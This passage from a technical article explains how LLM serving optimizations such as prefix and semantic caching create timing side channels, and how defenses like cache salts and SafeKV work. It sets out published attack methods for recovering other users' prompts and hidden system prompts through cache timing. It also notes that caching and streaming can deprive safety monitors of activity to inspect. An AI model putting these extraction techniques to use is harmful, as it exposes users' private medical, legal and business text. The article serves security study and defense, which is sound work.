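# Security and monitoring risks created by LLM serving optimizations

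## How do LLM servers save work, and what do their users share as a result?

A large language model (LLM) generates text one small piece at a time, and each piece requires a calculation with billions of numbers on expensive processors. LLM serving means running such a model for many users at once. Companies that do this use serving optimizations, which are techniques that reduce cost and delay. These include reusing earlier results, processing many users' requests together, predicting parts of an answer ahead of time, and choosing a server or a model for each request. These techniques also place different customers' data on the same hardware and make the speed of one person's answer depend partly on what other people have asked.

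Operators try to save work because the hardware is expensive. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* (Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov), which describes how the network company Cloudflare runs such models, reports that Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5 needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors just to load. Memory is also scarce. *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey by Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), contrasts LLMs with older deep learning services, which kept nothing between requests. A long conversation with an LLM can occupy tens of gigabytes of processor memory. The survey lists leaks of prompts between tenants, the customers whose requests share hardware, among the risks of sharing that memory.

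### From gateway to answer

A request first reaches a gateway, the provider's public entry point, which checks the customer's credentials and forwards the request to a server. The server runs a serving engine, software that runs a model for many users at once, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces the rest of the path through vLLM's code as of August 2025. A front-end process splits the prompt into tokens, short units of text such as a word or part of a word. It then picks the least busy of several copies of the engine, scoring each copy by the number of requests it is running plus four times the number waiting.

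The engine's scheduler keeps a queue of waiting requests and a list of running ones. At each step, the scheduler selects requests, the model makes one pass over the tokens that need processing, and the engine adds the new tokens to the answers and checks whether any answer has ended. The scheduler gives requests that are already producing answers priority over new ones.

An LLM answers a prompt in two stages. Prefill processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. Decode then produces the rest one at a time, with each new token depending on all the tokens before it. For every token, each layer of the model computes a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that the model uses when processing later tokens. The engine stores these in a KV cache while the request runs, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text at every step.

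By Gordic's formula, the stored keys and values for 16 tokens take up 2 × 16 × (key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number) bytes in each layer. The 2 accounts for storing both keys and values, and a head is one of several attention units that work in parallel. Suppose a model has 32 layers, eight key-value heads of size 128 and two bytes per number. Sixteen tokens then need 64 kilobytes per layer, or 2 megabytes across all layers, and a prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 1.3 gigabytes.

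Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while memory limits the speed of decode, because the processor must load the model's weights and the KV cache again at every step. Time to first token is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. On a long prompt, prefill accounts for most of this delay, because the model must process the whole prompt before it can produce a token. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) measured this delay in *PrefixBench-H100*, using a model of about 7 billion parameters on a single H100. With no reuse of earlier work, vLLM's median delay rose from 25 to 345 milliseconds when they added 8,192 tokens to the front of each prompt. Queueing adds to the delay. With 32 requests kept in progress at once, the average wait in vLLM's queue reached 154 milliseconds, about a fifth of the median time to first token in that test.

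During decode, chat services usually stream the answer, sending tokens to the user as the model produces them. When the answer ends, the engine returns the request's memory to a shared pool that the next request draws from.

### Reusing the start of a prompt

Much of the text sent to an LLM server repeats text from earlier requests. An application puts the same instructions before every question. An agent, a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, resends the whole conversation at each step. Prefix caching reuses the KV cache of an earlier request when a new prompt begins with the same tokens. Both vLLM and Nvidia's engine TensorRT-LLM enable it by default. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls it "almost a free lunch" because it does not change the model's outputs.

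vLLM divides the KV cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default and gives each full block a cache key, a fingerprint that a hash function computes. (Cache keys have nothing to do with the "keys" in the KV cache itself.) The fingerprint covers the tokens in the block together with the cache key of the block before it. A prompt of 50 tokens yields three:

- cache key 1 = hash(tokens 1–16)
- cache key 2 = hash(cache key 1, tokens 17–32)
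- cache key 3 = hash(cache key 2, tokens 33–48)

Tokens 49 and 50 sit in a fourth block that no other request can use yet, because vLLM caches only full blocks. If someone sends the identical prompt a minute later, all three full blocks match and the model has two tokens left to process. A prompt that matches for 40 tokens and then differs can reuse only two blocks, so the model recomputes everything from token 33 onward, including eight tokens that were the same. A prompt that differs only in its first token matches no blocks, because the change alters cache key 1 and, through it, every later cache key. Matching is this strict because a token's keys and values depend on the text before it, so the same sentence after a different opening has a different KV cache.

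The cache also stores the model's answers. Once the model has processed 14 tokens of its answer to the 50-token prompt, the fourth block is full and other requests can match it. When a request ends, its blocks return to the pool with their contents and cache keys intact, and they stay reusable until the engine needs the space. People can therefore share cached blocks even if they never used the server at the same time.

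According to its prompt caching guide, OpenAI requires at least 1,024 tokens for caching on GPT-5.6 and later models, keeps cache entries for at least 30 minutes by default, and mostly ends reusable prefixes at the ends of messages. It does not share caches between organizations.

The time saved is easy to estimate. If a server prefills *r* tokens per second and finds *c* of a prompt's *n* tokens in the cache, prefill takes roughly (*n* − *c*) / *r* seconds. A realistic round figure for *r* is 10,000: in Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, the company gives about 10,160 tokens per second for GLM, a large open model from the developer Z.ai. A 10,000-token prompt then takes about 1 second with an empty cache and about 0.1 seconds when 9,000 of its tokens are in the cache. (With 16-token blocks the exact number would be 8,992, because 9,000 is not a multiple of 16.)

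Real speedups are smaller because the formula ignores fixed overhead and the work of reading the cached tokens. In tests by Shewale and colleagues, the cache covered 92% of the input at the longest prefix. The formula would predict a twelvefold speedup, but the delay fell from 345 milliseconds to 53, a factor of 6.5. That difference is still large, and vLLM's developers warn that an adversary could infer what a cache contains from such differences in delay.

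### Other ways to save work

Early serving systems ran each batch of requests until the last one had finished. Continuous batching revises the batch at every step, so that, as *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) explains, a new request takes the place of one that has ended. Paged memory makes this practical. The engine gives each request small blocks of memory as its text grows, much as an operating system does for programs, instead of reserving one long stretch in advance. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced this method and vLLM, and reported two to four times the throughput of the best earlier systems. Tenants therefore share both the pass through the model and the pool of memory. On Cloudflare's servers, hundreds of requests read and write pages of the same physical KV cache, and only correct bookkeeping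 keeps their data separate. Cloudflare notes that at its volumes, even a one-in-a-billion mistake would show up regularly.

A semantic cache stores finished answers. When a question arrives, a small model converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cache compares this vector with those of earlier questions. If one is similar enough, the user receives the old answer and the LLM does not run. This saves more work than prefix caching, where the model still writes a new answer. However, users now share whole answers, and two questions with similar vectors can need different replies. *LaCache* (2026) aims to make such caches robust.

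In speculative decoding, a fast method proposes several tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) reports that this sped up the model T5-XXL by a factor of two to three with identical outputs. The gain depends on the text. Chen and colleagues find the method especially useful when a model calls a software tool, because the format of the call is largely predictable. In its basic form, speculative decoding shares no data between users, but the main model accepts more of the proposed tokens in some passages than in others, so the speed of an answer varies with its content.

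A mixture-of-experts model processes each token with only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, so it can hold far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Moonshot's Kimi models and GLM both have this design. When providers spread the experts over several processors, the same expert processes tokens from many users. The copies of the engine also have to stay synchronized. If one copy has work, vLLM makes the idle copies run a dummy pass so that the busy one does not get stuck waiting for them, as Gordic describes. Customers on separate copies are therefore not fully isolated from each other.

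Disaggregated serving runs prefill and decode on separate machines and sends the KV cache between them. On a single machine, one user's long prompt can delay other users' answers. According to *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026), engines can reduce this interference by splitting long prompts into chunks, while separate machines remove it but require moving the KV cache. After Cloudflare switched to disaggregated serving, its 90th-percentile time per token fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes how two such systems, Splitwise and Mooncake, treat the KV cache as a resource that any machine in the cluster can fetch. Cloudflare uses Mooncake's software to share the cache this way and lets it overflow from processor memory onto solid-state drives. Traces of a prompt may therefore exist on several machines and remain there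 longer.

"Routing" has three meanings. Expert routing chooses which experts inside a mixture-of-experts model process a token. Request routing chooses which server handles a request, and model routing chooses which model answers it, for example a small model for an easy question and a large one for a hard question. Request routing often depends on what each server has cached as well as how busy it is. OpenAI routes requests partly by a hash of their opening tokens, so that similar prompts go to the same machine. Cloudflare asks its customers to label requests that belong to one session. When its heaviest internal users did so, the share of input tokens that came from the cache at peak times rose from 60% to 80%. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) reports that some schedulers serve the requests with the most reusable text first. With such a scheduler,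 a request's place in the queue can depend on what earlier customers sent.

### Observers and failures

A side channel leaks information through a by-product of a computation, such as timing or size, rather than through its output. What an observer can learn depends on their position, and the evidence covers three kinds of observer.

Another tenant has no special access, but can send their own requests and time the answers, or read the number of cached tokens that a provider such as OpenAI reports with each answer for billing. A tenant can be a separate company or one of many people using the same company's application, who may share that company's cache. For this reason, OpenAI lets developers give each of their customers a separate cache identifier.

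Someone watching the network, such as an internet provider or Wi-Fi operator, sees the traffic between a user and the service. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets, and a streamed answer produces a long series of packets.

The remaining observer has access to the server or its logs, as an employee or an intruder might, and needs no side channel. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) reports that services usually encrypt user traffic but almost always process, move and store the KV cache in plaintext. OpenAI is at least a partial exception, since its guide mentions encrypted storage. The KV cache contains numbers rather than words, but this gives weak protection, since *CachePrune* (2026) cites earlier work that recovers the input from exposed entries. *CachePrune* itself covers only side channels, on the grounds that tenants of a real service cannot look at the KV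 cache directly. Each paper is right about the observer it considers, but a defense against one observer may not stop the other.

An observer can learn something from by-products such as a delay or a packet size even when the engine computes every answer correctly and sends it to the right person. Because the signal comes from the optimization itself, a provider can remove it only by giving up some of the saving or sharing it among fewer users.

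Users' data actually mixes when a fault puts one customer's text, or the KV cache computed from it, into another customer's request. The recipient may then see that data just by reading the answer. Cloudflare disclosed such a fault in *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) reports 155 affected answers.

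In the third case, a check lacks the data it needs, although nobody learns anything they should not. Providers use safety monitors, which may be classifiers, probes or reviewing models, to check prompts, answers or a model's internal activity for harm or misuse. Optimizations can remove the computation that a monitor was meant to observe. In the example of the 10,000-token prompt, the model processes only 1,000 tokens afresh, so a probe that reads its internal activity during prefill receives nothing new for the other 9,000. If a semantic cache supplies the answer, there is no internal activity to read. Streaming causes a similar problem because the user has already read the first sentences by the time a monitor can judge the whole answer.

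## What can one user learn from a cache shared with others?

When two customers share a cache, one can sometimes find out whether the other has recently sent a particular text. They send the text themselves and measure how long the answer takes to begin, which is shorter if the server already holds the KV cache for that text. Researchers have used this signal to recognize documents that someone else uploaded, to fill in the private fields of a known form and, with much more effort, to reconstruct parts of prompts they knew nothing about. Most of these results come from servers the researchers set up themselves, and commercial providers have since restricted who shares a cache.

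### Why a cache hit is visible

A request is a cache hit if its opening is already in the cache, and a miss if the server has to process the whole request. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the difference for one token. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 billion operations. An Nvidia A100 processor performs at most 312 trillion operations per second. On a hit, the processor only has to read the stored keys and values, which take up 524,288 bytes per token in this model.

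- Miss: 14 billion ÷ 312 trillion per second ≈ 0.045 milliseconds per token
- Hit: 524,288 bytes ÷ 1.5 trillion bytes per second ≈ 0.00035 milliseconds per token

A hit is therefore roughly 130 times faster, but the time saved on one token is far too small to notice over the internet, where delays often vary by several milliseconds. By the same estimate, which assumes a processor working at full efficiency, 1,000 cached tokens save about 45 milliseconds on this model and about 450 on a compressed model with 70 billion parameters. When Song and colleagues timed online services with prompts of 200 to 2,000 tokens, hits and misses typically differed by several hundred milliseconds.

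The saving shows most clearly in the time to first token, because a hit shortens prefill and leaves decode as it was.

### What the prefix rule hides and what it exposes

Prefix caching only reuses text from the start of a prompt, so a guess about the middle reveals nothing unless everything before it is also right. Suppose a patient's diagnosis begins at token 300. If the patient wrote the first 299 tokens freely, an attacker would have to reproduce all of them before testing a diagnosis. But any user of an application may be able to supply those tokens if they are a template that the application puts before every question.

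The same rule makes step-by-step guessing possible in principle. Suppose a form asks for age, gender and medical condition, with 100, 2 and 500 possible entries. Guessing all three at once could take up to 100 × 2 × 500 = 100,000 attempts. If the cache can confirm each entry before the attacker guesses the next, it would take at most 100 + 2 + 500 = 602. For 16 tokens of free text and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the two maximums are 10<sup>80</sup> and 1.6 million. Using a language model to predict likely next words reduces the second number much further.

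The smallest possible step depends on the engine. The version of SGLang that Song and colleagues tested could match single tokens, while a guess in vLLM has no effect until it completes a whole block. When Song and colleagues simulated larger steps by requiring at least four matching tokens at a time, the share of tokens that their method recovered fell from 91.5% to 49.0%, and the average number of requests per token rose from 215 to 471.

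### From known documents to unknown prompts

The easiest thing for an attacker to learn from a shared cache is whether someone else has used a document the attacker already has. Song and colleagues built an application that summarizes documents with DeepSeek's commercial model. As is common, all users' requests went through the developer's single DeepSeek account, so the requests could share a cache. The attacker was an ordinary user with a list of 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens each. Using timing, the attacker could identify which of these another user had uploaded, with an average accuracy of 89% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The attacker learned no new text, but Song and colleagues point out that it can be a secret that a law firm is reading the papers of a particular merger.

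Forms leak more information because the attacker knows everything except the entries. In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) studied a medical consultation form with six fields: age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration and main complaint. They ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on vLLM with eight processors. The attacker knew the template and had used public conversations between doctors and patients to learn which entries tend to occur together. The form also padded some free-text fields to a fixed length, so later fields began at predictable positions.

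With no limits on the attack, Zheng and colleagues' most successful method recovered the disease in 67.5% of cases and the complete form in 49%, but needed about 500,000 requests on average. They then imposed limits that a real service might have: a cache that fills after 250,000 tokens, at most 5,000 requests per minute, and five minutes in total. The best result for the disease, which is probably the field a patient would most want to hide, fell only slightly, to 62%. The best result for the complete form was 12.5%. A fine-tuned language model that had recovered the disease in 54% of cases without limits recovered nothing with them.

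Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, directly compared attacks with different amounts of prior knowledge. Their attack, PromptPeek, used the order in which answers arrived, so it did not need to measure small delays. SGLang's scheduler served the waiting request with the longest cached match first, so a correct guess was answered before incorrect ones. They tested the attack on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with one A100 processor. The attacker knew how the scheduler worked and used the same model to propose likely words.

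The table shows how many prompts Wu and colleagues recovered in full. The fill-in prompts came from a marketplace and have blanks for personal details. The role prompts specify whom the model should imitate, and the instruction prompts give it a single task.

| Prompts tested | Attacker knew nothing | Attacker knew the template and sought the user's input | Attacker knew the input and answer and sought the template |
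|---|---|---|---|
| 180 fill-in prompts | 56 | 170 | 102 |
| 153 role prompts | 120 | 151 | 150 |
| 1,000 instruction prompts | 899 | 997 | 995 |

Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% for attackers with no prior knowledge, but this includes partly recovered prompts. Without that knowledge, attackers recovered only 31% of the fill-in prompts in full, compared with 94% of the entries when they knew the template. In one case, an attacker needed 60 guesses to find a user's gender, age, weight and height.

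Rare words were the main obstacle. When the attacker had some background knowledge, over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses. The token "Frank" in "Frankish Kingdom" took 24 guesses with such knowledge and 4,093 without it. In another prompt, 1,200 guesses did not find the first token of a Turkish sentence, while the English instructions around it took 129. A token the attacker fails to guess can end the attempt, because the attacker cannot test anything after it. A real attack would also take more requests than these counts, because Wu and colleagues counted guesses with only one other user on the server and left out the extra requests that made the order of the answers visible.

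In a prompt-recovery experiment, Song and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover text as short as one token. They built a chatbot on SGLang with a hidden system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The attacker could use the chatbot and send requests directly to the same engine over a local network. The attacker also had a large collection of similar system prompts, taken from a set of more than 350,000, to train a word predictor. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the attacker could recognize 88% of one-token cache hits from a single measurement, with 10% false alarms. Combining ten measurements raised detection to 99% and reduced false alarms to 0.3%.

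The full attack had a success rate of 89% and needed an average of 111 requests per recovered token. But on the better half of the 200 target prompts, it recovered only 11.6 tokens on average, about half a sentence. The longest recovery was 81 tokens. Song and colleagues blame the short recoveries on the word predictor, which they trained for only a few hours, rather than the timing signal, so a better predictor should recover more.

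On medical and financial benchmarks, the method in *OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) needed up to 12.48 times fewer requests per token than earlier approaches. This is some evidence that the request counts from 2024 and 2025 may not remain a barrier, so providers should not rely on them for protection.

None of these attacks reveals who wrote the text, which Zheng and colleagues consider a major limitation of their method. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker may still be able to identify the writer if the prompt contains a name or account number, or if the attacker knows that a particular colleague uses a particular template.

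### Semantic caches

A hit in a semantic cache is much easier to detect, because the model does not run at all. Song and colleagues found that hits took milliseconds and misses could take several seconds. In tests with GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, Zheng and colleagues distinguished hits from misses with 100% accuracy.

With a semantic cache, the attacker does not need the exact wording of another user's question, since a question with a similar meaning also produces a hit. But this makes a hit harder to interpret. It only means that someone asked something the cache treats as similar, whereas a hit in a prefix cache means that the opening tokens were identical.

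Song and colleagues tested this with a chatbot that used GPTCache and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The victim asked for help with a meeting about a named patient's treatment, in varying words, and also sent other requests. The attacker knew the general form of the request and wanted to confirm that a particular name was linked to a particular condition. With one attempt, the attacker detected 81.4% of the matching requests, with an average false alarm rate of 4.5%. With five attempts, the attacker detected 95.4%, with an average false alarm rate of 5.6%.

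Those averages make the method look more reliable than it is, because half of the non-matching requests were unrelated to the topic. When the victim had asked about the same person with a different condition, the false alarm rate was 11.6% with one attempt and 15.2% with five. The method was therefore least reliable at identifying the patient's illness, the detail that matters most to them. Song and colleagues suggest replacing names and other personal details with placeholders before the cache compares questions. In their prototype, this added about 6 milliseconds to each request.

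Zheng and colleagues applied the same idea to a legal advice service. Their attacker had learned from a public collection of 200,000 legal questions and answers in 13 areas of law. It found a close enough match for 43% of the hidden questions about infringement, the lowest share for any area, and for 100% of those about traffic accidents, property disputes, and demolition and resettlement. A match reveals the subject of someone's legal problem but not their exact words. Each area had only about 30 test questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

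Developers can easily add such a cache. In August 2024, Song and colleagues read the documentation of four cloud platforms and found that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock and Alibaba's platform supported semantic caching, while Google's Vertex AI did not. They did not test whether different customers shared the cached contents.

### The vLLM advisory

OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists the timing leak in vLLM under the official vulnerability number *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), with all versions before 0.9.0 affected. A fuller OSV advisory, *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, describes the test behind the entry. The testers ran a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100 processor with vLLM 0.5.1 and set the cache to work in units of two tokens.

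The advisory gives its results as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of hits a test recognizes against the share of misses it mistakes for hits, as the cutoff between "fast" and "slow" moves. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three hits take 40, 42 and 50 milliseconds and three misses take 45, 52 and 55. There are nine ways to pair a hit with a miss. The hit is faster in eight of them and loses only when 50 meets 45, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, uses an equivalent formula based on ranks:

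AUC = (*R* − *n*(*n* + 1)/2) / (*n* × *m*)

Here *n* is the number of hits, *m* is the number of misses and *R* is the sum of the hits' ranks when all times are ordered from slowest to fastest. In the example, the hits have ranks 3, 5 and 6, which gives (14 − 6) / 9, or 0.89 again.

The AUC is the share of hit-miss pairs in which the hit was faster, so 0.5 is what chance would give and 1 means that every hit was faster than every miss. The advisory reports an AUC of 0.571 when the matching prefix was one token long and 0.99 when it was eight.

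An attacker who makes the best possible use of one measurement would guess correctly about 55% of the time at an AUC of 0.571 and about 95% of the time at 0.99, assuming that both sets of times follow bell curves of equal width and that hits and misses are equally common. The advisory's claim that an attacker can "reasonably distinguish" hits from misses with one token is therefore overstated. The weak result is unsurprising because one token does not fill a two-token block.

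Even an attack with an AUC of 0.99 is most useful to someone who has only a few plausible guesses, because testing many texts can produce far more false alarms than real hits. If an attacker tests 1,000 texts, only one of which is in the cache, and wrongly flags 5% of the others, they get about 50 false alarms and at most one real hit.

OSV gives the vulnerability a severity of 2.6 out of 10, which counts as "low" under the standard CVSS scoring system. According to the entry, the attack works over a network and needs only an ordinary account, but it is complex and depends on an action by another user, presumably sending the prompt. The entry rates the loss of confidentiality as low and lists no effect on the system's integrity or availability.

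Changing the confidentiality rating from "low" to "high" would alone raise the score to 4.8, or "medium". The same rating applies to every installation of vLLM, although the consequences of a leak vary widely. For a company whose employees may all read the same documents, the leak hardly matters. In a medical service that puts every patient's answers into the same template, one confirmed entry could reveal a diagnosis. The score also doesn't account for how many people share a cache or how predictable their prompts are. Operators have to judge these things themselves, and they can use a cache salt to close the channel between tenants.

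### Tests of commercial services

Because laboratory results do not show whether customers of real services share caches, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. At each provider, they collected one set of response times from prompts that would hit a cache if the provider had one, and another from new prompts that could not. Without caching, the two sets should differ only by random variation.

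Gu and colleagues compared the sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the point where two distributions differ most. If 80% of the potential hits but only 30% of the misses have arrived within 300 milliseconds, the gap at that point is 0.5. The test takes the largest gap and gives the probability that one at least that large would arise by chance. They counted a result only if this probability was below one in 100 million, so false detections are very unlikely. To find out who shared a cache, they varied whether the earlier prompt came from the same customer or a different one.

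*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* reports caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI, shared the cache across customers. This is stronger evidence of sharing than Song and colleagues' August 2024 survey, which found that seven of 11 services responded faster to repeated identical requests. A faster response to a repeated request shows that a service reuses earlier work, but not that it reuses one customer's work for another.

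Gu and colleagues also concluded from the audit that OpenAI's embedding model, which converts text into vectors, is a decoder-only model, in which each token depends only on the tokens before it. OpenAI had not published the model's structure, but the model responded faster to texts that shared only their opening with an earlier text, as expected with prefix caching. Prefix caching cannot work in embedding models where every token can affect the representation of every other token, because a change at the end of a text alters the results for its beginning.

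Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings, and at least five made changes. Song and colleagues had reported their results to OpenAI and other companies in September 2024, and by late December the timing difference at OpenAI was no longer stable. According to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), commercial services now limit each cache to one organization, workspace or account.

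These limits can fail when a middleman combines many people's requests under one account. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, in November and December 2025. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept different customers' caches apart when Fahey sent them requests directly. But when two OpenRouter customers used the gateway's default settings, Fahey found shared caching at all three providers. It affected every tested request at Groq but only 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when each customer supplied their own credentials for the provider. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report but had not responded further when the paper appeared.

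In the audit, Gu and colleagues could not extract free text from other users' prompts, though they thought prompts with a known template might be easier to recover. The results also depend heavily on the test. Gu and colleagues found no timing signal on DeepSeek, whereas Song and colleagues could recognize uploaded documents there. One possible reason is the length of those documents, since caching saves more time when more text is cached.

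### Noise, load and time

Fahey's measurements show that variation in a real network can easily hide a cache hit. In the OpenRouter test with Groq, the provider's usage data confirmed that one customer's prompts were reusing text from another's. The two prompts shared 3,891 tokens, yet the average delay fell only from 0.396 to 0.365 seconds, and 250 pairs of measurements did not reach the strict level of proof that Gu and colleagues had used. When Fahey used Groq directly with a single account, hits were slower on average than misses. For some services, the count of cached tokens returned with each answer is a much clearer signal than the delay.

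Repeated measurements reduce noise, but the attacker's own requests can distort the results. After the attacker sends a guess, the server may cache it, so a second attempt can be fast even if nobody else ever sent that text. Song et al. and Zheng et al. both had to design their experiments around this problem.

Other users' traffic also weakens the signal. Abu Bakar measured this effect on a vLLM server that was also handling real requests, using an 8-billion-parameter model on one small Nvidia GB10 machine. The AUC was 0.650 with only the normal traffic and fell to 0.531, close to chance, when artificial requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement time. It rose to 0.574 when the overlap was nearly complete. Most of the loss appeared as soon as the artificial traffic started, and adding more made no clear difference. Abu Bakar concludes that tests on quiet servers overstate how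 reliable the attack is, but does not treat load as a defense.

Load also shortens the life of cached text, because the engine needs the space sooner. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the recovered prompts became shorter once more than 200 users were active. Each simulated user sent about 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request per second. Reducing the processor's memory from 80 to below 70 gigabytes had a similar effect. Engines that move the KV cache to ordinary memory or disks remove this obstacle to the attack. Commercial providers now keep cached text for between about five minutes and 24 hours, according to Sun and Xiao, and longer retention gives an attacker more time.

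Large services are also harder to attack, because a guess has to reach a server that can use the victim's cached text. Wu and colleagues left this problem to future work and ran all their experiments locally. Routing similar prompts to the same machine, as OpenAI does, makes a guess more likely to reach such a server.

The latest results suggest that a busy server offers less protection than Abu Bakar's figures imply, at least for longer texts. Sun and Xiao point out that a cache hit speeds up both its own request and every request waiting behind it, because the engine finishes the first one sooner. They measured this effect on a vLLM server while replaying traffic recorded from a real service. At up to half of the server's capacity, a single test could show whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. The test was at least 98 percentage points more likely to indicate "cached" when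 the text was there than when it was not. Detection remained possible even if the provider hid the faster response of the hit itself.

Sun and Xiao could still detect texts of 4,096 tokens or more when they spread the traffic over two or four servers, with a router that sends similar prompts to the same server. The advantage ranged from 66 to 100 percentage points. With their test, an attacker can only check whether a text they already have is in the cache. Recovering an unknown prompt would take many such tests, and the victim's text would have to stay in the cache throughout.

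## How can caches be separated, and what does separation cost?

An operator can stop users from probing each other's cached text by giving each user a separate cache. The server then has to compute and store common text, such as an application's system prompt, once for every user. This adds little delay on a quiet server but can more than triple the time to first token on a busy one. Researchers have designed caches that share only some text, or that share everything and hide the time saved. These designs recover much of the lost speed, but all leave some prompts exposed.

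### Separate caches

vLLM separates caches with a cache salt, an optional value that a request can carry. The engine mixes the salt into the cache key of the first block:

- cache key 1 = hash(salt, tokens 1–16)
- cache key 2 = hash(cache key 1, tokens 17–32)

Because each key depends on the one before it, a different salt changes all of them, so two requests with the same text but different salts match no blocks. Requests with the same salt can still share, so an operator can assign one salt to each user, company or other group whose members trust each other. This separation only works if different inputs never produce the same key. SHA-256, vLLM's default hash function, makes such a collision extremely unlikely. vLLM also offers a faster, weaker function and warns that collisions could leak private information between tenants.

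Suppose 100 tenants use the same 2,000-token system prompt. In the 32-layer model from the earlier example, a block of 16 tokens takes up 2 megabytes, so the prompt fills 125 blocks, or 250 megabytes. If the tenants share a cache, the server stores these blocks once. If each tenant has a different salt, the server stores 100 copies, which take up 25 gigabytes, almost a third of the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100. At 10,000 tokens per second, prefill for the system prompt takes a total of 0.2 seconds with sharing and 20 seconds without it. The extra copies also push other text out of the cache.

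The caching benefit lost by giving each user a separate cache depends on whether users mostly repeat their own text or each other's. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of reuse in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*. In a collection of long conversations, the reuse rate was 31% within users and 9% between them, so separate caches would keep most of the benefit. In a collection of prompts for many different tasks, the rate was 0% within users and 63% between them, so separate caches would keep none of it.

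vLLM's documentation describes salting as protection "without compromising performance". That holds only if tenants have little text in common or the server has capacity to spare. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, tested 64 tenants who shared one long opening on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At 8 requests per second, separate caches increased the time to first token from 86 to 88 milliseconds. At 16 requests per second, close to the server's capacity, they increased it from 542 to 1,858 milliseconds, because the repeated prefill work made requests queue.

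### Who shares a cache today

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, organizations do not share caches, but requests within one organization can reuse each other's entries. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes the cache-sharing rules of other commercial services and of vLLM, while Chu and colleagues describe SGLang.

| Service or engine | Who can share a cache |
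|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in one organization |
| Anthropic | Users in one workspace (previously one organization) |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Users in one subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users in one account |
| Google Vertex AI | Users in one project |
| vLLM | Everyone on the server, unless requests carry different salts |
| SGLang | Everyone on the server |

The commercial rules do not separate people who use the same company's application, so its developer has to do that. OpenAI's cache identifiers are one way, and the layout of the prompt is another. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends this order:

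1. the system prompt
2. an identifier for the user or session
3. material that the application adds from documents and tools
4. the user's own text, after validation

All users can share the system prompt, and the identifier makes everything after it different for each user. In the example with 100 tenants, the server would store only one copy of the 125 blocks. A single salt per tenant would prevent this sharing because it changes the key of the first block.

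NVIDIA advises developers to use identifiers that are hard to guess and contain no personal data, and to change them periodically, though each change makes the user's own cached text unusable. Material added to the prompt comes after the identifier because it can be sensitive too. For example, if a travel assistant adds the date to each prompt, a cache hit could reveal when someone else asked the same question. NVIDIA also suggests monitoring for large numbers of nearly identical requests and turning prefix caching off for high-risk uses.

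Chu and colleagues tested a cache that shared only the system prompt, which was about 8,192 tokens long. This cache was slightly faster than SafeKV, their own more elaborate system.

### Sharing text that looks harmless

SafeKV is more useful when users have other text in common, such as public documents. It treats each new cache entry as private to the user who created it and checks it in the background for personal information. Other users can reuse the entry only after it passes. Simple rules first search for patterns such as phone numbers and email addresses. A model with 1 billion parameters then checks what the rules did not catch and refers uncertain cases to the main model, which is also given the earlier conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests need this last check.

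Chu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can open any number of accounts and time every token of an answer. On average, the attacker could not reliably distinguish cache hits on sensitive text from misses in more than 94% of test periods. In multi-turn conversations, separate caches added 50% to the time to first token on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and 118% on DeepSeek-R1, while SafeKV added 12% and 34%, respectively. Across all tests, SafeKV processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches.

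A sensitive entry becomes shareable if every check misses it. Chu and colleagues write the probability of this as a product:

P(leak) = *a*<sub>1</sub> × *a*<sub>2</sub> × *a*<sub>3</sub>

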